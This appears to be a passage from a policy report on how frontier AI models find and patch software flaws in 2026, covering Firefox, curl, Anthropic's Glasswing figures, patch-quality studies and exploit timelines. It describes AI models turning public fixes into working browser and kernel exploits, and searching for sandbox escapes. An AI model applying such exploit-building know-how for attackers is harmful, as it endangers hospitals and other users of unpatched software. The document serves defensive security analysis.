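The overlap between searchers also gives a rough estimate of the number of flaws. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. If two independent searchers find 100 flaws each and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 (100 × 100 / 50). If only 5 are the same, it probably has about 2,000.

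### Two users of the same model

Defenders and thieves who use the same AI model should find more of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe showed would help the defender. This overlap also makes delay more dangerous, because the thief is more likely to have found any flaw that the defender has found but not yet fixed.

There are signs that this is happening. Lbath and colleagues report that in October 2026, three parties disclosed the same flaw in PHP, a language many websites use, within six weeks of one another, and that attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. These are only examples, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 measurements for AI searches.

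More overlap would also make the fish-counting method misleading. Two searches with the same model might find almost exactly the same flaws because they tend to miss the same ones, and the estimate of how many are left would then be too low. A stronger model, or the same model with different instructions, might find many more.

### How an AI search works

Asking a chatbot whether a piece of code is safe works badly. Mozilla tried something similar with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and got too many false alarms to use it widely. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the breakthrough to a harness, software that lets a model run code and check its own findings.

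For the invented image library, the model might start by mapping where outside data enters the code and what the program does with it. It finds that a file supplies the width and height, and that the program multiplies them to decide how much memory to set aside. A large enough image might make the product roll over, so the model makes an image listed as 65,536 by 65,537 pixels and opens it in a copy of the program with a memory checker running. If the checker reports a write outside the reserved memory, the model has found a reproducible flaw. If an earlier step rejects the image, the model moves on to another possible flaw.

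Mozilla runs many such searches in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each assigned to one file. In the basic instruction, Mozilla says little more than that this part of the code contains a bug and that the model should find it and build a test that triggers it. Other software then removes duplicates and passes the findings to engineers. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a compartment meant to contain any damage. When the model searches for ways out of the sandbox, it may rewrite the code inside, as if an attacker had already taken over that part.

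Once the harness exists, swapping in a better model is easy. Mozilla built its harness with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to anyone, and was ready when it got Mythos Preview. A thief would need a harness too, but could build one with public models before stealing anything.

### From planted flaws to real ones

In August 2025, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest between systems that had to find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

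The contest is still useful because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could count the misses. Nobody can count the misses in real software, so Lbath and colleagues rate systems by precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. Models that anyone can use now do very well by that measure. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial service open to any customer. In October 2026, a published harness used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to examine code in commercial use, and 94.5% of the resulting reports proved true. Mythos Preview's confirmed share was slightly lower, at 90.6% of the findings that independent firms assessed, but those findings included flaws in code that experts had examined for years.

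High precision saves defenders a lot of checking, but it doesn't show that they are running out of flaws to find. A system could report ten flaws, be right about all of them and miss a thousand. Someone has to search the same code repeatedly to learn whether fewer flaws remain.

### Firefox, release by release

Firefox is one of the best cases for studying whether defenders can find dangerous flaws first, because Mozilla has used frontier models on it since February 2026 and publishes what it fixes.

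| Release | Security flaws | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 148, early 2026 | 22 | Flaws that Opus 4.6 found |
| Firefox 150, April | 271 | Flaws that Mythos Preview found |
| Release of late September | 76 | All the flaws Mozilla listed |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 | All the flaws Mozilla listed |

The September figure comes from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), and the October figure comes from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). After the first results, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

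If the supply of flaws were shrinking quickly, Mozilla should have been fixing fewer by autumn. The number did fall, but by less than the table suggests, because Firefox now has a new release every two weeks (OpenNET, *Релиз Firefox 161*, 2026). At the pace of Firefox 159, Mozilla would fix about 360 flaws a month, compared with 423 in April and 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The September release suggests a much lower pace, so the trend is hard to read. Each memory flaw that Mozilla finds internally also now gets its own advisory, instead of sharing one with a batch of others (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). The April figures in the table count individual flaws, so the comparison is still fair, but a count of advisories would show a false jump.

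The share of flaws rated high severity has hardly changed. Mozilla gave that rating to 180 of the 271 flaws Mythos Preview found (66%) and to 108 of the 167 in Firefox 159 (65%). A search nearing its end might be expected to find mostly trivial flaws.

Outsiders were also still finding serious flaws. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with at least six high-severity ones, most of them in the part of the browser that runs web pages' code. Mozilla doesn't say what tools she used, but one well-equipped search had clearly missed many flaws that another could find.

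None of this proves that old flaws are as common as ever, because engineers add new flaws as they change Firefox each day, and the models used to search for flaws have improved since April. Mozilla wrote in May that it was pleased with its progress but had not found all the hidden bugs.

A high rating also doesn't mean that an attacker could take over a computer. Mozilla assumes that a memory error of this kind is exploitable and doesn't check. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that brokers who offered up to $3 million for a Chrome zero-day in 2024 were paying for a reliable, working attack, which is much more than a bug. To take over a computer through Firefox, an attacker usually needs at least one flaw to run code inside the sandbox and another to escape it.

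Defenders don't have to find every flaw. If they removed every way out of the sandbox, the flaws inside it would matter far less. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the basic templates from which the browser's privileged code builds its objects. Mozilla locked those templates by default instead of fixing each case. It later saw in the logs of its AI searches that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

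### What happened to curl

curl is a program and library for moving data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. It is a harder test for AI than Firefox, because it is much smaller, at about 176,000 lines, and people had searched it heavily before Mythos Preview existed. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in under a year, including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

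In May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, Stenberg's team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The model found nothing in the most heavily used code. Stenberg thought the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and that the model was, at best, a little better than earlier tools, though he thought AI tools in general were far better than anything before them.

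Curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, although in May the software had seemed to be running out of flaws. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, found six of them and says that Stenberg's post set off a wave of research. The September release fixed only nine, but the maintainers had refused vulnerability reports throughout July to get some rest. The October release fixed 22, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

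By November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. The project had published 237 in its entire history by mid-October, so roughly a third of its known vulnerabilities were confirmed in 2026. AISLE has found 35 vulnerabilities in curl over the past year or so, more than any other group or person ever has.

Almost all of these were minor. The exception was a flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic reported on 15 September, using the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects. It was one of only three flaws that curl has rated high severity since 2021. If a program using curl uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could make the program use memory it had already freed. This was much more likely to crash the program than to let the server run code on the victim's machine, which was possible only in rare conditions.

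The May scan covered the same protocol, HTTP/2, and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities anywhere in curl. Stenberg doesn't say when the mistake entered the code, so either Mythos Preview missed it or somebody added it afterwards. Either explanation suggests that defenders will probably have to keep searching. If the scan missed it, one pass by a frontier model isn't enough, and if it was new, even a project with unusually careful maintainers can add a serious flaw within four months of a thorough search.

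The same service sent curl 45 more reports in November. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so earlier counts aren't quite comparable. Stenberg described the problems as more theoretical than the ones users report, and said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

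This is closer to what we would expect near the end of a search. The total number of flaws found is not falling, and Stenberg expects more. But if dozens of skilled people and several AI systems search curl for a year and find only one flaw that would worry most users, dangerous flaws may be scarce there. A single serious find in September is too little evidence to tell.

### Whether flaws are running out elsewhere

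Few other projects have published results from repeated AI scans in enough detail to compare. The CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, is a broader but cruder measure. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July through October 2026.

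Old flaws are the most useful ones to count, because new code can't explain a rise in reports of them. Lbath and colleagues counted reports of serious flaws at least ten years old. From July to October, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of these per month as in 2025, and the team saw no sign that such flaws were running out. The age is known for most flaws in the Linux kernel but for only 2% to 3% of other flaws, so this is mainly evidence about Linux.

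We would also expect a rising count early in a successful clean-up. If finding flaws suddenly takes much less effort, the count will rise at first and fall only once the easy flaws are gone. The catalogue can therefore show that the decline hasn't started, but it can't rule out a later one.

Entries about flaws that companies and projects published for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from outside researchers and reward programmes rose 1.6 times. Before 2026, the outsiders' entries had been growing faster. Lbath and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that code owners have gained most from AI searches so far. The comparison leaves out attackers, the group that matters most, because they don't publish the flaws they find.

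### What defenders could search to exhaustion

Defenders have the best chance of finding the dangerous flaws first in small programs that do one job and seldom change, such as the image library. A model can read all of the library at once and test every place where outside data enters, and defenders can cheaply repeat the search when a better model appears. They may already be close to this goal in the oldest and busiest parts of curl, since Mythos Preview found nothing there after years of other searches. Narrow barriers inside larger programs, such as the checks on data leaving a browser's sandbox, are also promising if their designers keep them small.

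Whole browsers and operating systems are too large to clear of every flaw, and thousands of people keep changing them. The realistic aim is to remove flaws faster than engineers add them. In May, Mozilla was planning to have models scan each change to Firefox as it arrived, and curl's maintainers already use AI reviewers on proposed changes. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says these reviewers catch real mistakes but some still get through.

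Much of a hospital's software lies in between. An X-ray viewer may be small enough to search thoroughly for flaws and may change only a few times a year, but its manufacturer decides whether to search it.

Even when models stop finding flaws in a small library, a stronger model may still find more. A reasonable test is to run a clearly stronger model on the code and see whether it finds anything serious. If two or three generations in a row find nothing, few dangerous flaws are probably left. To run this test before a thief does, defenders have to get each new model first.

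## Whether the flaws that are found get fixed

A thief can still use a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. Since April 2026, AI models have found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. Part of the delay comes after a fix exists, while hospitals and other users wait to install it. But much of it comes earlier, between a model's first report of a flaw and the maintainer's release of a fix.

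### Project Glasswing, from candidate to patch

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it offered $100 million in credits for using its models. Partners in the project search their own code, and after a month most of them had each found hundreds of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes running totals, so outsiders can follow that part of the work.

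A search produces a candidate, which may be only a crash or a suspicion. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how severe it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on its dashboard for 2 November:

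| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In May the figures were 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%.

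Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the firms confirmed, or 31%. Its total of 5,087 reports also includes flaws that no firm had reviewed, so dividing that total by 6,009 gives a misleading 85%. Some of the unreported findings were already known or not worth fixing. Anthropic says that many others are real and still waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

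The 3,225 unreviewed reports may also include false alarms, which nobody needs to patch, but these probably have little effect on the patch rate. If the unreviewed reports were as accurate as the findings the firms reviewed, the share of real flaws patched would be 13% rather than 12%.

Timing matters more, because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, about three-fifths of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

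Checking is also falling further behind. Between May and November, the number of candidates grew by about 14,900, while the firms checked at most about 4,600. At that pace, they would need around three years to check the candidates they already have.

### VulnCheck's criticisms

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry contains little more than a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. The hash lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck compared the ledger with the dashboard about five months into the project and found several problems.

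Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own figures from May show a similar gap. Reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 62%. Both comparisons suggest cutting Claude's counts of serious flaws by around two-fifths.

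Garrity also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 the ledger listed as fixed, and therefore doubted the claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. The dashboard gave a higher count of 421 fixes. Another 18 flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, as would be expected if findings wait a long time for review.

Anthropic has since explained some of this in *About this dashboard* (2026), without mentioning VulnCheck. "Withdrawn" can mean that the company retracted a finding, that the issue was already known, or that an edit to the details created a new entry, so a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false alarm. The share confirmed as real also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A rate of 94% therefore means that the model rarely reports bugs that don't exist, but not that 94% of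 its findings are new and worth a maintainer's time.

In November Anthropic also lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports sent, after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings. Some maintainers presumably spent time on the same bug twice. The company says it lists the public identifiers of flaws only after the disclosure period ends, which may be why some of the lists don't match. It has not explained there why the dashboard had more than twice as many fixes as the ledger.

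### Why maintainers are the bottleneck

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The company said in May that a serious bug took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only patched bugs, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported.

Writing the patch can be the easy part. In the invented image library, the patch was four lines, but the maintainer also had to reproduce the flaw, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code and check that ordinary X-rays would still open. If hospitals were using older versions, the maintainer might have to adapt the fix to each one. Sistany argues that this work accounts for most of the cost of a repair, so AI that writes patches faster won't help much. That is plausible, but he knows of no published breakdown of the costs that would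 settle it.

Just reading the reports takes time. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick needed 30 minutes to an hour to understand each security report before starting on a fix. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, or seven or eight each on average, so at that rate a typical project would need about four to seven hours to read its share. Most volunteers could manage that if Anthropic were the only sender and the reports were spread evenly. Neither is true. Curl received dozens of reports from one service in November, and researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale, according to Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*. (GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the site where most open-source projects keep their code.)

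Companies that fix their own code do much better than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, its business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. The security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

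The comparison somewhat overstates how well the companies do, because Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many others the customers found and didn't fix. Still, a company can order its engineers to spend next week on security, which nobody can order volunteers to do.

### Sending fewer reports, with fixes

GitHub and Microsoft tried doing more of the work before contacting maintainers. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, including ImageMagick and the networking library Netty (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

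A Microsoft model first searched for flaws, and GitHub's security team removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand, spending about two days on each project, and worked out a fix for each confirmed flaw. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in official releases, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

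That is a fix rate of 56%, compared with 12% for Glasswing. But the six projects weren't typical, because all had already received money from a GitHub security fund, and six projects are much easier to look after than 680. It's also unclear how many real flaws the teams mistakenly discarded, and someone with a stolen model could exploit those. In addition, 41 of the fixes had not yet reached an official release. If any were already in a project's public code, attackers could study them before users had a release to install.

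OpenAI is funding a similar but larger effort, Patch the Planet, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits work directly with maintainers. In the first week, they proposed 64 code changes to 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). In later, undated totals, the firm lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, 1,357 of them as confirmed. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466, about a third of the confirmed bugs. Many of the bugs are in one program, Scapy, a tool for inspecting network traffic, and many of those only make it stop reading.

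Both projects got a higher share of flaws fixed than Glasswing did, and both had skilled people check the model's findings before sending them to maintainers. This makes sense if maintainers' time is the bottleneck, but it shifts part of the bottleneck to the checkers, who are also scarce.

### How good AI-written patches are

This shortage would matter far less if AI could write patches that maintainers could trust without much checking. The most widely reported study of the question, F.L.A.W.E.D. ("Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects") from the password-manager company 1Password, found that AI usually couldn't.

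Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious flaws in open-source software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel, for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. All six had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. Each had needed a complicated fix across several files, functions or routes through the code.

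OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each tried to patch every flaw 540 times. The researchers varied the instructions and how much the models could test their work, and sometimes gave them wrong information. Both models then graded the patches, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

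| Result | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the flaw and broke nothing | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

The last three figures come from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. For example, one program passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often filtered out suspicious characters instead of making the proper repair, which was to replace the component with a safer one.

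Wheeler (2026) describes the study's main weaknesses in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. The study covered only complex flaws, used the models' default reasoning settings, and included instructions that forbade testing or asked for the wrong fix. The success rate rose to 31% with correct guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Bad instructions therefore explain only a small part of the failures. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also criticises the study for arithmetic errors and for ignoring earlier academic work.

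The paper also had no human comparison. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile but useful critique, points out that the first human fix was defective too in the two projects where the paper allows a check, though two cases are far too few to give a rate.

Two other studies from 2026 got better results on more ordinary flaws. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University tested models on 112 bugs from 84 projects and checked the patches with the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the real fixes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 213 tasks, tests patches more thoroughly. It attacks each patched program with many variations of the original input, and it compares the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version.

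| Study | Best model or models tested | Stopped the known attack | Passed fuller checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mierczuk and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 86% | 26% |
| Northwestern, reported by Pogorelec | Opus 4.7 | About 90% | About 61% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 59% |

The 86% figure comes from a later Trail of Bits review of about half the patches. Trail of Bits has a stake in the dispute, because the 1Password paper criticised two patches from Patch the Planet, but the firm agrees that blocking one attack isn't a full repair.

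The invented image library shows why the two columns differ so much. The test image was 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 tall. A model could stop the crash by rejecting any image taller than 65,536 pixels. But an image 131,072 pixels wide and 32,769 tall would still make the multiplication roll over, so the flaw would remain. Also rejecting every image wider than 1,000 pixels would remove the flaw, but the library could then no longer open most X-rays. The proper fix is to check the multiplication itself. In PatchBench, about half of the best agent's failed patches that Shen and colleagues examined were like the height limit. They added a check that was too close to the crash and too narrow to remove the cause.

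Raising the computing budget from $5 to $25 a task increased the best agent's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. PatchBench deliberately uses flaws whose cause is not where the program crashes, so models should do better on simpler flaws. But 7% of the patches it accepted from the best agent left part of the cause in place. None of the three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

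If a model's patches are right 60% of the time, they are useful to an expert who can recognise the wrong ones, but a tired volunteer may be worse off than with no patch, because a bad patch can look finished. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that checking a complex patch properly can take as much understanding as writing one. Patches for simple flaws should be quicker to check, and better automatic tests would help with both kinds. The cost of running the models hardly matters, since an attempt costs two or three dollars in both the 1Password study and PatchBench.

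### Flaws that are known but not fixed

As a result, the number of documented but unfixed flaws keeps growing. Sistany argues that this number matters more than the number of flaws found, and that a known but unfixed flaw may be worse than an unknown one. One reason is that a list of confirmed flaws saves an attacker the work of finding them. He thinks such a list is more valuable to an attacker than the source code itself, yet companies often keep it in an ordinary issue tracker with the same access rules as everything else.

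A simple calculation helps to test this. Suppose attackers have a chance q of finding a flaw themselves and a separate chance s of stealing the list it is on. If nobody on the defending side looks for the flaw, its chance of reaching attackers is q. If defenders find it and never fix it, the chance is:

    q + (1 − q) × s

This is always higher than q, so the known flaw is worse over that period. Defenders gain only if they fix enough of what they find. The table uses invented figures and assumes that defenders either fix a flaw before attackers get it or never fix it.

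| | Attackers with weak tools | Attackers with a stolen frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that they find the flaw themselves | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that they steal the list | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that they get the flaw if defenders never fix it | 14.5% | 55% |
| Share of findings defenders must fix to come out ahead | 66% | 9% |

So Sistany's warning applies mostly to attackers who couldn't have found the flaws on their own, and who would gain a lot from a stolen list. A thief with a frontier model could find many of the flaws anyway, and against that thief, looking for flaws would be slightly better than not looking, even at Glasswing's 12%. That advantage would disappear if the list were twice as easy to steal. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a published fix reveals the flaw to attackers. And it leaves out the benefit of knowing about a flaw before it is fixed,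 since a hospital could switch off the faulty feature in the meantime.

Sistany argues that a stolen list of flaws would be dangerous but doesn't measure the danger. Anthropic holds details of thousands of confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported, and of more than 30,000 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. The six firms, GitHub and the maintainers hold parts of the same information. A spy who got into Anthropic to steal weights might well look for the findings too. Anthropic's cap on how fast data can leave its networks helps protect terabytes of weights, but it would hardly slow the theft of the findings. Even at a megabyte each, the 6,009 confirmed findings would total about six gigabytes.

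Sistany also expects the flaws that remain to be worse than average. He argues that companies make the easiest fixes first, which leaves the design mistakes that attackers value. He admits exceptions, such as a memory error in code that reads files from strangers, which is easy to fix and very useful to an attacker. The flaw in the image library is of this kind.

Glasswing's early results don't fit his prediction especially well. By May, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported but only about 2% of the rest, so they seem to have been choosing at least partly by severity. However, most of the less serious reports had not been through any outside check, so maintainers may have trusted them less. The serious flaws that remain could also still be the hardest ones to fix, since a flaw's severity doesn't determine how hard it is to repair.

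Sistany's remedies are fairly modest. He wants companies to count, for each release, how many confirmed flaws they fixed and how many they are shipping, and to have a named person accept the unfixed ones in writing and set a date to review them. He also wants companies to protect the list of unfixed flaws according to how sensitive it is. An AI developer should probably guard it as closely as the model weights. Slowing the search to match the pace of repairs would keep the list shorter, but it would leave more flaws for a thief to find first.

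### Money and people

Most of the new money has gone to finding flaws. Anthropic's $100 million in credits pays for running models and doesn't give volunteer maintainers an income. The company has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, the open-source security programme, to help maintainers process and sort bug reports. GitHub funds maintainers directly and also works with Alpha-Omega, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*.

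GitHub's security fund gives each project $10,000, along with training and expert advice, and has supported 188 projects, according to a summary by Plushcap. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, $10,000 would pay a maintainer for two and a half weeks of full-time work. If all 188 projects received that amount, the total would be about $1.9 million. Operation Patchlight had asked for $300 million for 2026 alone.

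Outside engineers may help more than the grants. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of its engineers for Patch the Planet, and two other security companies, Calif and HackerOne, help check and report the findings, as Hussain notes. But an outsider's fix usually needs a maintainer's approval, and in Trail of Bits' running totals, another 213 fixes were written and waiting for it.

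## Whether fixes reach hospitals, power grids and other running systems

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and a hospital may need months to install it. Organizations that were slow to install fixes used to have some protection, because turning a fix into a working exploit took rare skill and a lot of time.

### Attacks built from Firefox's fixes

Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public code before it releases the version that contains them. It describes the fixes in that code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report. In October 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into attacks before users received the updated version.

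The test covered the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. For each one, GLM-5.3 got the browser, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version came out. After an opening instruction, it worked alone for up to 48 hours. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions, at about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

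Preparation cost much more than the $1,000 needed for each version. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early trials and a realistic test environment. An attacker would need some of the same preparation, but only once. After that, keeping up with a browser that ships an update every week would cost about $52,000 a year.

Public fixes alone were not enough to attack the newest versions, and every successful attack on them also used a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, so attacks of this kind should now be harder. The team also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. The evidence is strong for one browser over about six weeks but weaker for software in general.

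Even when source code is secret, attackers can find the flaw an update fixes by comparing the program before and after the update. Anthropic gave 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, to Mythos Preview. The model built 8 complete exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. It also used 18 Firefox fixes to build 8 exploits that ran an attacker's code. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when Anthropic switched off their safeguards.

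Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. If a fix is public for a week before its release and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an attack, users are exposed for five days before they can get the update. Developers can eliminate those five days, but a hospital then takes months to install the update.

### Embargoes and rumours

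Secrecy is supposed to protect users until a fix is public. Under an embargo, everyone who needs to prepare a fix agrees not to disclose the flaw before a set date. For the invented image library, that group might be the maintainer, several distributors and the makers of a dozen X-ray viewers.

The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents undermine this arrangement. He found that his agents could find a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, and that he could have exploited it well before the public patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him and another programmer, Simon Willison, who thinks open-source projects will need new ways of handling such flaws.

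A rumour about a flaw helps attackers by narrowing their search. If a program has 2,000 files and a model can search each one for $5, searching them all costs $10,000. If an attacker hears that the flaw involves image sizes, and only 20 files deal with those, the search costs $100. Every company that joins an embargo is another possible source of such a rumour.

We can't tell from one programmer's experience how often a rumour is enough, but there has been at least one serious failure. In October, two critical flaws in PHP leaked before they were patched. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure.

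Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix. Madhavapeddy proposes faster patching and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). This seems right for software that updates itself. But it also shortens the embargo, which gives the makers of X-ray viewers less time to prepare, so more of them will still be testing their updates when attackers learn of the flaw.

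### Fixes missing from released versions

Sometimes a fix is public but no released version includes it. Most projects keep a main copy of their code, where they prepare the next version, and separate copies of the versions people already use. A maintainer who fixes a flaw in the main copy has to backport the fix, which means adapting it for each older version the project still supports.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looks for security fixes that were never backported, meaning copied to older versions of the software. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he said his searches had returned thousands of results, including serious flaws in well-known projects. Some of the results may be harmless. In the worst cases, though, the maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw, and the note attached to the fix often included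 a security advisory number. Nisimi blames small teams that backport by hand, or that set up automation and then don't use it.

If the image library's maintainer fixed version 5 but not version 4, a hospital whose viewer used version 4 could install every update it was offered and still have the flaw. AI should be good at backporting fixes to older versions, because the model only has to adapt a fix that is already correct. Lbath and colleagues cite one AI agent whose backported fixes for the Linux kernel were all accepted by maintainers.

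### How long attackers and defenders take

Demonstrations show what attackers could do with a published fix. Lbath and colleagues also collected records of what they have done so far.

| Interval | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a private report to the vendor's fix (median, Zero Day Initiative) | 96 to 119 days in every year since 2016 | 148 days in the most recent quarter, from only 28 cases |
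| From a patch to the first observed attack (mean, Mandiant) | 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023 | −7 days in 2025 |
| From a flaw's public record to its listing by the US government as under attack (median) | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 | 2 to 5 days in 2026 |
| From a flaw's public record to the first public exploit (median) | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 | 5 days in 2026 |

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimates that the average attack now starts a week before the patch. The government's list shows no acceleration. Both can be true, partly because Mandiant's figure is a mean and the list's is a median. A few zero-days exploited long before their patches can make the mean negative, even if most attackers still wait for the patch. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws three days after their patches and a fifth starting 47 days before its patch, the mean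 is −7 days and the median is 3 days.

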